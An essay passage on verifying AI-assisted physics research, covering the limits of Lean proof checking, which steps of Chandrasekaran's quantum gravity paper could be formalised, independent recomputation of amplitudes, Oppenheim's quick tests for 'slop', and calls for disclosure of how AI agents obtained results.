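Weak existence means that a sequence of approximations has at least one limit. This may not be enough, because different selections of terms from the same sequence can have different limits. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the numbers stay within a fixed range, so some selection of them must approach a limit, but the odd-numbered terms give 1 and the even-numbered terms give −1. Woit also complains that OpenAI's "unified completion" of the Standard Model has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. A proof checker cannot detect either shortcoming, because neither is a gap in the proof.

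Axioms for gravity raise the same difficulty. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. Similarly, a theorem about all theories that satisfy certain axioms can be true even if no theory satisfies them. The axioms can also be too weak. A theory with a single quantum state, in which nothing happens and every amplitude equals 1, appears to meet all five conditions in Chandrasekaran's Appendix E, but it contains no gravitons or black holes. Showing that the axioms describe gravity requires constructing an example that satisfies them and comparing its behaviour with general relativity.

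### Which steps could go into Lean

Some parts of the paper are already precise enough to formalise and check by computer. They include the classical limit that a clock reading sets on the corner's area, the convergence of sums between normalised states, the infinite family of states in JT gravity, and the equivalence of the two sets of axioms when the trace is finite. These are among the least doubtful steps, so checking them would mainly rule out algebra mistakes.

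Formalising the proof that a diamond has finitely many states would be more useful, because it would settle the argument about circularity. In Lean, every assumption a proof uses must be either proved or listed in the theorem. If the proof has to assume a finite trace, the file won't compile until someone adds "the trace is finite" to the listed assumptions, where readers can see it. One could then look for a system that satisfies the other assumptions but has an infinite trace, which would prove that they don't imply a finite one. JT gravity is an obvious starting point, although it lacks the limit on area.

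The rest isn't ready to be formalized, because nobody can state the theorem that the Hamiltonian is self-adjoint until someone has defined the operator and the states it acts on. Chandrasekaran would also have to specify the state ω and prove that some states survive the limit on the clock, which he now supports with a heuristic estimate. The paper's length is a smaller obstacle, since OpenAI's models finished the Lean version of their Yang-Mills proof on 16 October, about five weeks after producing the proof in ordinary language on 9 September.

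Physicists can also check a calculation without Lean by doing it another way. In *AI and Chiral Fermions* and the posts around it, Woit describes how people at Anthropic asked Claude for a nine-loop scattering amplitude in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. The computing cost between $1,000 and $2,000. They then sent the answer to Lance Dixon, a specialist whose techniques allowed him to validate it. Chandrasekaran's amplitude for a pair of gravitons appearing and disappearing on a null cone would suit this kind of check. He writes it as a sum and obtains a finite formula, although expanding the terms in powers of G before adding them up produces a logarithmic infinity. A second physicist could repeat the sum independently or evaluate it numerically. Agreement would confirm the calculation, but not the quantum theory it starts from.

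### Separating sound work from slop

Oppenheim expects many more AI-assisted papers on quantum gravity, most of them "slop", meaning plausible but worthless text produced in bulk. He says anyone can quickly check whether a theory obtains black hole entropy by counting microstates, whether it is diffeomorphism invariant, and whether it reduces to general relativity in the classical limit. In his judgement, Chandrasekaran's paper passes none of these checks.

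The checks are quick because a reader only has to look for the count, the proof of invariance or the operator on which the limit depends. A paper missing any of these does not yet present a complete quantum theory of gravity, but it could still be good research, since neither loop quantum gravity nor string theory would pass all three checks in full. His own theory may also have trouble with the first check, because a classical gravitational field has no obvious set of discrete states to count. The checks are therefore more useful for spotting exaggerated claims than for telling slop from honest but unfinished work.

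Oppenheim, Tobias Osborne and Danielle Loader describe further ways of separating signal from slop in a public document, *How to train your slop cannon*. Oppenheim also wants the field to agree on tests before the next candidate theory arrives, and asks researchers in each approach to publish a list of its obstacles, as he has done for postquantum gravity. A list drawn up in advance prevents an author from choosing only the tests that a theory passes. But a language model could write a convincing paragraph about each obstacle on the list, so a referee would still have to check whether a paper solves an obstacle or assumes it away. Oppenheim warns that the next paper may be harder to see through.

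In a September post about mathematics, which appears alongside *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit argues that anyone who uses AI agents should explain in detail how they obtained the result, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. For an OpenAI proof about fluid flow, he asked for the models, the training data, the prompts and the dates. A group of mathematicians set up to advise OpenAI has also called for details of how such results are achieved.

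A record of this kind could save physics referees a great deal of time. If Chandrasekaran had marked the steps that Astra proposed and explained how he checked each one, critics would know where an unnoticed assumption was most likely. Craig's account of his work with Astra comes much closer to providing such a record.
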